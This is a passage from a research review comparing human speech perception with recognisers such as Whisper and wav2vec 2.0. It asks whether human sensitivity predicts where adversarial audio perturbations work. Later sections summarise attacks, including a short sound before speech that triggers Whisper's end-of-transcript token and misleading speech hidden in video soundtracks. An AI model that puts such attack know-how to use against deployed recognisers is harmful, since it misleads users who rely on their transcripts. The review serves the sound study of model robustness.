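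This is not an exact reversal of the human result, because people in the classic experiments judged whether the speech sounded intact, while the probes tested whether the missing sound could be identified. A listener who notices a silent gap in "taxonomy" may still know that the missing sound is "m". The probes also cover only the encoder. Gessinger and colleagues mention earlier work showing that Whisper's encoder retains information about the type of background noise, so the decoder may be able to tell a burst of noise from an "s".

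Some correct answers may also have been guesses. Of the 60 target sounds, 47 were "n", "r" or "l", which the study classes as alveolar (made with the tongue just behind the upper teeth). A probe that always answered "alveolar" would have been right about place 78% of the time. The results were best for "n", even when the sound was missing, and the researchers suggest this may be because "n" is so common in English.

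Wav2vec 2.0, like people, did better with real words than with invented ones. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high in real words for place of articulation and 2.5 times as high for manner. Whisper showed no such difference, but it may store information about words mainly in its decoder, which the study did not examine. Gessinger and colleagues describe a study of French homophones that found the information needed to tell them apart in Whisper's decoder and in the middle of wav2vec 2.0's encoder.

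When silence replaced only the target sound, the probes identified its place of articulation from wav2vec 2.0's representations about as well as when the sound was present but mixed with noise. An occlusion test that silences a single consonant can therefore leave much of the information about it in the neighbouring sounds.

### When the next sound explains a change

Some wrong sounds are normal in fluent speech. In "clean pan", speakers often pronounce the "n" as "m" because their lips are already closing for the "p". Phoneticians call this place assimilation. Listeners usually still understand "clean", and they do so more readily when the next sound could have caused the change. They recognise "clean" less readily in "cleam spoon" because an "s" would not turn an "n" into an "m".

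Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, played such phrases to the base version of wav2vec 2.0 without a separate language model. In the first experiment, a speaker deliberately changed the final consonant of 16 words, such as "clean", "bad" and "great", always producing a non-word. The researchers measured how often the model wrote the original consonant and compared this with an earlier experiment in which 26 Americans heard the same recordings and judged whether the sentence contained the original word.

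Both the model and the listeners recovered the original consonant more often when the next sound explained the change. Overall, the model recovered it more often than the listeners did, and still recovered it 40% of the time when the next sound did not explain the change. The paper's conclusion says this happened "rarely", which is hard to reconcile with 40%.

The results varied a lot between words. The model wrote "clean spoon" for "cleam spoon" in all three test sentences, but it never corrected "tam belt" to "tan belt", although the following "b" explains the "m". The 48 recordings in each condition contained only 16 different phrases, each in three sentences, so a few words could have affected the averages considerably. The pattern still held when a second speaker recorded the phrases.

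A phrase's frequency in the training data explains only part of the effect. The model corrected "mab brother" to "mad brother", which never occurred in that data. It left "greak match" uncorrected in two of three sentences, although "great match" occurred 43 times.

A second experiment used changes that produced another real word. In "a quick rum picks you up", the speaker might have meant "run", since the "p" could have turned the "n" into an "m". In "a quick rum does you good", only "rum" is possible. The model again wrote the original consonant more often when the next sound explained the change, but it usually wrote what the speaker had pronounced. It therefore probably corrected so many changes in the first experiment partly because the changed forms weren't words. Wav2vec 2.0 seems to have learned something about which letter sequences form English words, even without a language model.

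Pouw and colleagues also traced how the next sound affects the result. When the model corrected an "m" to "n", its early and middle layers represented the sound as "m", and its later layers shifted to "n". To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on "thim leaflet", which it transcribed as pronounced, and "thim packet", which it corrected to "thin packet". They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from the second run into the first.

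Copying the early layers' activity for just the "p" of "packet" changed "thim" to "thin", and copying it for the whole word had no greater effect. In later layers, copying worked only at the changed word, which suggests that information about the "p" had already reached that word. The early-layer result held in several other examples. These results show directly that one sound can change how a recogniser interprets the sound before it.

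Listeners are also biased towards sound sequences that their language permits. English words can begin with "tr" but not with "tl", so people who hear an ambiguous sound between "r" and "l" after a "t" tend to report "r". According to Gessinger and colleagues, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) used a classic experiment of this kind to show that wav2vec 2.0 has a similar bias. Gessinger and colleagues also mention a 2018 study in which a neural recogniser was trained on words containing an ambiguous sound. It then classified more of these sounds as "l" or as "r" depending on which words had contained them, as people do after similar exposure.

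### Does Whisper use timing as people do?

The speed of the surrounding speech can change which vowel people hear. In English, the vowel of "peel" is usually longer than that of "pill". Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, found that slower speech roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds before an ambiguous vowel made it seem shorter, so people heard "pill" more often. Slower speech in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before the vowel had the opposite effect.

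They used this finding to make synthetic speech clearer for 56 French speakers listening to English. Their system slowed words with a long vowel, such as "peel", and the speech just around them, but left words like "pill" unchanged. The table shows how often the listeners chose the wrong word in sentences with one test word.

| Timing | Errors on words like "peel" | Errors on words like "pill" |
|---|---|---|
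| Unchanged | 60.2% | 16.9% |
| Whole sentence slower | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Targeted slowing | 29.5% | 16.9% |

Whisper responded differently. On a larger set of similar sentences, it got 21.4% of the test words wrong with unchanged timing and 16.4% wrong when the whole sentence was slowed, but targeted slowing barely helped. Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration the way people do to tell such vowels apart.

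The types of error make this conclusion less certain. With unchanged timing, 28.6% of the errors were words outside the test pair, such as "peak" for "peel". This share rose to 68.4% when the whole sentence was slower and 70.8% with targeted slowing. If these are shares of all errors on the test words, confusions within a pair, such as "pill" for "peel", fell from about 15% of test words to 5% when the whole sentence was slower. Targeted slowing would have reduced them to about 6% if its total error rate was close to 21%.

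So Whisper may have used the longer vowels to tell the pairs apart while making more mistakes of other kinds, perhaps because the altered speech was unusual. The French listeners had fewer chances to make such mistakes because they chose from four words, whereas Whisper could write anything.

The difference the study found between Whisper and human listeners applies only to second-language listeners in these tests. Native English speakers hardly responded to the timing changes when the vowels were clear, but they did respond in noise or when a vowel was ambiguous. Testing Whisper and native speakers on the same noisy sentences would be a fairer comparison.

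### Context and expected wording

Whisper and people also differ in how much sentence context helps them recognise a word. Chen, Kwong and Creel (2024), in *Accented sentence and word recognition*, compared Whisper with 75 people on 300 English sentences spoken with American or Spanish accents. Some sentences had a predictable last word, as in "the farmer milked the cows", and others had an unexpected one, as in "the farmer milked the nose". The researchers also cut out the last words and tested them alone.

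People recognised the last word of a sentence better than the same word heard alone only when the sentence made it highly predictable. Whisper also did better with predictable sentences, but any sentence helped it somewhat, even one that made little sense. People did better than Whisper on the isolated words.

Whisper recognises words better in unhelpful sentences than in isolation, but this may have little to do with the sentences' meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper may have been trained on few single-word recordings, or that it may need a longer stretch of audio than people do. Either would make it unusually poor at isolated words, so almost any sentence would seem to help.

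Context from an earlier sentence had no effect on the recognisers in the assimilation study. Pouw and colleagues played "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" before "a quick rum picks you up". In the human experiment, this kind of introduction led people to consider "run" as well as "rum", but only when the next sound could explain the change. It did not make wav2vec 2.0 more likely to write "run". In a brief test, Whisper recovered the original consonant more often than wav2vec 2.0 but was also unaffected by the earlier sentence. The two findings about Whisper may be compatible, since the helpful words came from the same sentence in one study and from the previous sentence in the other.

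Expected wording can also override the sound. Kang (2026), in *MONDEGREENSEVAL*, tested this with mondegreens, misheard phrases such as "kiss this guy" for the song lyric "kiss the sky". The benchmark has 190 pairs from songs, conversation and prayers, all spoken by a synthetic voice. Kang played the misheard version to recognisers and counted how often the transcript was closer to the familiar one, excluding transcripts too garbled to resemble it. The table shows this confusion rate for clean audio and two levels of random noise.

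| Recogniser | Clean | SNR 5 dB | SNR −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Whisper medium | 8.4% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| Whisper small | 8.4% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| Whisper base | 8.4% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

The rates for most Whisper models rose as the noise got louder, which fits the idea that their decoders rely more on familiar wording when the sound is unclear. Wav2vec 2.0 produced no usable transcripts in the loudest noise, so its 0.5% rate does not show that it was less likely to output the familiar phrases.

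But some of these errors may have an acoustic cause rather than come from familiar wording. At an SNR of 5 dB, wav2vec 2.0 made them about as often as Whisper large-v3 and Whisper tiny, even though Kang included it as a comparison without a language model. The errors were also much more common between similar-sounding phrases, at about 19% for the closest pairs on clean audio and below 5% for the most dissimilar pairs at every noise level.

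Kang also compared the probabilities that Whisper assigned to the two versions of each phrase. The familiar version had the higher probability in 72% to 80% of pairs, even though the clean audio contained the other one. This is hard to reconcile with a confusion rate below 9%, because a decoder that finds the most probable transcript should have chosen the familiar phrase far more often. The probabilities may partly reflect how unusual the misheard phrases look as text.

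Preventing Whisper from using its own earlier text did not change the results. Kang takes this as evidence that the preference is built into the model's weights, but also notes that the setting removes only text from earlier segments. The recordings were single phrases, so there would have been little or no earlier text to remove.

This test had no human listeners. Whisper received the odd version of a lyric and sometimes wrote the original, which is the reverse of a mondegreen, where someone hears the original and understands the odd version. People who know the song might well make the same mistake as Whisper.

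### Has anyone tested position on its own?

None of these studies varies the position of an error within a word while keeping the sound and its loudness the same. Natural slips occur at different positions, but the sounds, words and speakers differ too. The restoration study always altered the start of the last syllable, and the assimilation study always changed the last consonant of a word.

The best-supported similarity to human listeners is that wav2vec 2.0 takes account of the next sound when it interprets a changed final consonant. Two experiments found this, and both had existing human results for comparison. Two studies of wav2vec 2.0, one of its encoder and one of its transcripts, also support an advantage for real words. For Whisper, the strongest evidence is that it recovers the intended words from most slips, but no one has tested listeners on the same slips. No study has shown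 that either recogniser shares people's particular difficulty with a wrong first sound.

A wrong first token could cause Whisper to get the rest of a word wrong, whereas in a CTC recogniser any special weakness at the start of a word would have to come from the encoder.

A direct test could replace "m" with "n" at the start, middle and end of words of similar length and frequency. These sounds suit the test better than "p" and "t", which English speakers usually pronounce with a puff of air at the start of a word but often don't release at the end. Researchers would need to match the length and level of the replaced sounds, and check how many other words each altered word could be mistaken for. They could then count how often listeners, Whisper and a CTC recogniser still identify the intended word.

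## Can human sensitivity predict where an attack will work?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Human sensitivity may be a partial guide, because listeners and recognisers depend on some of the same parts of words. But people don't share some of recognisers' worst known weaknesses.

The hypothesis is that, across positions in a set of words, the more a wrong sound reduces human recognition, the more a perturbation at the same position raises a recogniser's error rate. Mismatch sensitivity is the drop in the share of listeners who recognise the word when the sound at that position is wrong. Positional vulnerability is the rise in the recogniser's error rate when a perturbation of fixed size covers the position. For example, if 90% of listeners normally recognise a word but only 60% do when its first sound is wrong, the first position has a mismatch sensitivity of 30 percentage points.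 If the recogniser's error rate on that word rises from 5% to 45% when the perturbation covers the first sound, the position's vulnerability is 40 points.

Loud, long or early sounds might score highly on both human sensitivity and vulnerability to attack, and anyone can identify those sounds from the recording. So human sensitivity is worth measuring only if it predicts vulnerability better than loudness, length and type of sound do.

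### The closest existing studies

The closest studies compare people and models without testing attacks. *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech* (2019) used gating, which plays longer and longer fragments of a word, to test a model that links speech to pictures. The paper likens its altered recordings to adversarial examples but doesn't attack the model. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes a later gating study by Merkx and colleagues on the same kind of model. The model had more trouble recognising nouns when many other words shared their opening sounds, as theories of competition between words predict for people.

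Trinh and Mandel make the closest comparison of positions in *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*. They covered eight sentences, such as "bin red in E two again", with noise loud enough to make them unintelligible, but left randomly placed gaps that let some speech through. They looked for the parts of each sentence that tended to be audible when the listener answered correctly and hidden when the listener did not. Four people judged about 3,200 of these recordings in total, and one expert listener judged half of them.

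People relied heavily on the beginnings of words, including the burst of "two", the first "s" of "six" and the opening glides of "white" and "red". They didn't consistently use the final "s" of "six", even where it was nearly as strong as the first. The four numbers in the sentences (two, six, eight and zero) differ in their last sounds as well as their first, so the last sound could also have identified the word.

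A neural-network recogniser used some of the same strong, low-frequency regions as people. But it did not use certain changes from silence to loud sound above 3,000 Hz, including those in "two" and "six" that people used. An older statistical recogniser depended mostly on regions with little speech energy. The neural recogniser was closer to people overall, but some of its differences from them were at word beginnings, where listeners are thought to be most sensitive.

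This is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Both recognisers predate Whisper, the noise was random, and the human listeners knew the eight possible sentences. Only one sentence contained "green", so anyone who heard that word could identify the whole sentence. The neural recogniser also received much milder noise than the listeners did, yet it identified 48% of the sentences and they identified 64%, based on the published counts.

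### Why the two might agree

Listeners and recognisers have to tell the same words apart. "Bear" and "pear" differ only in their first sound, so damaging that sound removes evidence that both people and machines need. Removing the "l" from "plant" leaves "pant", and removing the "t" leaves "plan". The changes that turn one word into another depend on English, so they are the same for people and machines.

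The argument is weaker for long words. Few words sound like "dictionary", so a system can miss any one of its sounds and still identify it from the rest. Two systems could therefore rely on different sounds and be equally accurate. If this argument explains why the hypothesis is right, the hypothesis should hold best for short words that sound like many others.

Training a model on a listening task can also give it human-like weaknesses. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a neural network to follow one speaker among several. Although they did not train it to imitate people, it tended to fail in the conditions where people failed. It also predicted new effects of attention, which they then confirmed in human experiments. However, following the wrong speaker is a different kind of failure from mishearing one altered sound.

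Some evidence from attacks also fits the idea that recognisers fail when one speech sound moves towards another. Liao and colleagues required the output of their feature attack to stay close to natural speech. When they dropped that requirement, the audio sounded worse and the attack on Whisper did less damage, so unnatural changes were not the most harmful ones in that set-up. The requirement may also have helped because the vocoder works best on speech-like input. However, the changes that misled Whisper did not stop people from understanding the speech well.

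### Why they might not

The most damaging known position for an attack on Whisper is just before the speech, where a short sound can trigger the end-of-transcript token. Mismatch sensitivity is undefined there because there is no speech sound to get wrong. The hypothesis therefore covers, at best, positions inside words.

Even inside words, a recogniser may depend on something that listeners ignore, as Abdullah and colleagues argued about the weak components of a sound. Playing people words with wrong consonants would show how much they need the consonants, but it would not test the components they barely hear.

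Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and the rounding slightly changes each calculation. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) hypothesizes that an adversarial recording made for a model at one precision may produce a different transcript when the same model runs at another, while ordinary speech produces much the same one. If so, a perturbation's success depends partly on rounding, which is even further removed from human hearing, and many perturbations would barely succeed. This wouldn't tell us where they work, because one position could still be more vulnerable than another on average even if a slight change in rounding could make any individual perturbation fail.

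### Sounds that only a model treats as the same

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest evidence that a model can recognise words without processing them as people do. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. To make a model metamer, the researchers adjust white noise until it produces nearly the same activity as a real recording at one chosen stage of the model. If the model is a good account of human hearing, people should recognise the same word in the metamer and the recording.

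Two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip were compared with twenty people doing the same task, who chose from 793 words. Metamers that matched the original speech in the networks' responses at an early stage stayed recognisable to people. When the metamers were matched at later stages, human recognition fell sharply and the clips came to sound like noise, although the networks still recognised them as well as the original speech.

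Most of this mismatch seems specific to each model. Other networks often failed on the same metamers, and their accuracy was a good predictor of human accuracy. So two recognisers with similar accuracy may have different blind spots, and human sensitivity can't match both.

A metamer is a large change to a sound that people notice but that has little effect on the model's response, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change that affects the model but that people don't notice. A model could be prone to one without the other. Across 17 auditory models, those more robust to adversarial perturbations tended to have metamers that people recognised more easily (a correlation of 0.63), but this came mainly from the difference between models trained with and without adversarial examples. There was no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained models.

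Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in most cases, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Human sensitivity might therefore better predict where an attack will work on an adversarially trained recogniser. This is a guess, because Feather and colleagues altered whole clips and did not compare positions within them.

### Two predictions that point to different places

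The claim that human sensitivity predicts where an attack will work can mean that recognisers fail most at the positions where people are sensitive, or that people don't notice changes at the positions where they are insensitive. If a word's first sound matters most to listeners, the first interpretation favours attacking the beginning of the word, while the second favours attacking the end.

If both predictions are true, an attacker would face a trade-off, because the most damaging positions would also be the most noticeable. If only the second is true, some positions could combine heavy damage with little risk of detection, so evidence against the main hypothesis would be bad news for defenders.

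The second prediction also depends on what "insensitive" means, because people can notice a change and still understand the word. Nafez and colleagues tested both noticing and understanding with their planted noise patterns. Twenty people each heard 50 recordings and tried to identify the altered word, choosing from three candidates or "none". They were right 42.4% of the time. Once they knew where the pattern was, they rated the word clear or understandable in over 94% of cases.

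Nafez and colleagues describe 42.4% as only modestly above guessing. How often people actually heard the pattern depends on what they did when they heard nothing. If they picked one of the three words at random, they would have heard it in only about 14% of trials. If they chose "none", as they should have, the figure could be the full 42%. The patterns covered all or most of each word, so the test can't show which part of a word hides noise best.

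*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) more clearly separates noticing from understanding. The attack added misleading speech to video soundtracks, and the target model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answered questions about the videos. Sixteen people rated the added speech at different volumes.

| Volume setting | People noticed the voice | People understood every word | Attack success |
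|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

At the middle volume, most people noticed the voice but hardly anyone understood all of it, so a test that measured only understanding would make the attack seem well hidden.

In the table, human noticing and attack success rise together perfectly, but only because the added speech gets louder. A test of the hypothesis that let loudness vary between positions could find the same agreement even if position itself had no effect.

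### The measure can misstate the gap

A poor test of listeners can make people and machines look more different than they are. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, showed this with an older kind of attack, in which an algorithm generates a garbled command that works on a recogniser but that people supposedly hear as meaningless noise. Participants in the original 2016 study wrote down what they heard, and the study reported that none of them understood the clips.

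Lepori and Firestone used the same method to make new clips aimed at CMU Sphinx. Listeners asked to transcribe the clips freely again failed almost completely. Those who heard the clips once transcribed 0.6% of them correctly, and those who could replay them transcribed none, compared with 97% and 99.1% for ordinary synthetic speech. The researchers then ran five experiments, each of which asked 100 recruits to choose between two answers.

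| Experiment | Task | Correct (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| 2 | Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, with the choices shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

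In experiment 4, people who played the clip only once, and so heard it with no hint about the words, still chose correctly 69.8% of the time. The results also held when the researchers included everyone who had failed the attention checks.

These scores are well above chance but modest. If people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they knew it in about 29% of trials. Two of the three words would often have been enough to answer the sums, although Lepori and Firestone argue that people had to understand every word. Someone who heard "six" and "two" but missed the word between them would know that the answer was 8 or 4. The wrong option was random, so the choices usually included only one of those numbers. The phrases in experiments 3 and 4 were also the 20 that people had found easiest to classify in experiment 2.

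The main point still holds despite these objections, since people got some information from clips they could not transcribe. Relying on transcription could also hide a real relationship between human sensitivity and vulnerability. If listeners fail at every position, as they did in the transcription test, all positions get the same score and no correlation can appear. With most perturbations in this field, scores are instead uniformly high, because people transcribe the speech almost perfectly wherever the perturbation falls. A useful test has to allow scores to differ between positions, for instance by adding mild background noise or timing the responses.

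Lepori and Firestone also say that a more sensitive test can reveal differences as well as similarities. Their clips were entire garbled commands, so their results don't show how listeners respond to a small change at one point in clear speech.

### What would settle it?

A decisive test would use the same words for people and recognisers. Researchers could record a few hundred words with the same number of sounds, matched for how common they are, and place each in the middle of a sentence. This placement would prevent Whisper's weakness at the start of a recording from being mistaken for a weakness at the start of words. Matching the words would remove the effects of word length and word frequency that Chiquier and colleagues found.

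To get the human scores, one group of listeners would hear each word with a single sound replaced and choose the word they thought the speaker meant. A second group would press a button when they noticed anything wrong. The two tasks would give separate scores for the two predictions.

For the recognisers, the researchers would compute the best untargeted perturbation they could find at each position, keeping duration and local SNR constant. They would then repeat the test at equal absolute level, and with random noise in place of the perturbations. If human scores predicted the damage from random noise as well as they predicted the damage from the perturbations, the scores would be measuring how hard a sound is to recognise in general, not where a deliberate attack works.

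The recognisers should also receive the recordings with wrong sounds, as wav2vec 2.0 did in the experiments by Pouw and colleagues. If a recogniser's own difficulty with wrong sounds does not predict where perturbations disrupt it, there is little reason to expect listeners' difficulty to do so.

A test would need to measure damage to the target word separately from damage to the rest of the sentence, as Trinh and Mandel (2020) did in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*. They hid the regions their maps marked as important with noise, then compared the recogniser's accuracy on the target word with its accuracy on the other words for a given share of speech energy hidden. Their maps did better than simply picking the loudest parts of the word. When noise hid the 89% of the energy that each method ranked as least important, the recogniser still got 29%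 of target words right with the maps and 22% with the loudness rule. Human sensitivity scores should also have to beat a similar loudness rule.

The test needs several architectures because a result from one may be specific to its decoder or training. It should include at least a CTC recogniser, Whisper and an RNN-transducer, with more than one trained version of each where possible. If human scores predicted vulnerability in the CTC recogniser but not in Whisper, the difference between their decoders would be the first explanation to check.

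The final step is to predict vulnerability in new words. The researchers would use half of the words to fit two formulas, one that predicts vulnerability from loudness, length and type of sound, and another that adds the human scores. They would then compare the formulas' predictions on the other half. A simpler check is to use the human scores to guess the weakest position in each new word. With six positions per word, a random guess is right a sixth of the time. Guesses based on the human scores would have to be right clearly more often than that, and more often than choosing the loudest sound.

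Even if the two scores measured perfectly related quantities, their correlation would fall below 1 because both contain measurement error. Suppose repeating the human experiment gives scores that correlate at 0.7 with the first set, and repeating the attacks gives a correlation of 0.8. The highest correlation to expect between the human and attack scores is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. Feather and colleagues calculated similar limits when they compared their models with brain responses.

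### Why five positions are not enough

Suppose a small study tests the five sounds of "plant" and ranks them from most sensitive (1) to least (5).

| Sound | Rank for listeners | Rank for the recogniser | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| l | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| n | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| t | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, is

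ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 5 and a sum of 4, this gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no overall relationship, so 0.8 looks like strong support.

But five sounds have only 120 possible orders, and 8 of them agree with the listeners' ranking at least this well. A correlation of 0.8 or more would occur about 7% of the time even if the recogniser's weak points had nothing to do with human sensitivity. The result is also unstable, because a measurement error that swapped the recogniser's ranks for "l" and "a" would have lowered the correlation to 0.5.

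Anyone who used the human scores to pick a single position would also have missed the recogniser's weakest point, because listeners are most sensitive to the "p", while the recogniser is weakest at the "l".

Testing more positions would reduce the role of chance. With 20 unrelated positions, a correlation of about 0.45 or stronger, positive or negative, would arise by chance only around 5% of the time. Four words of five sounds each would not provide 20 unrelated positions, because sounds in the same word share a speaker, a sentence and a set of competing words. The number of different words therefore matters more than the number of positions, and any estimate of uncertainty should treat each word as one unit.
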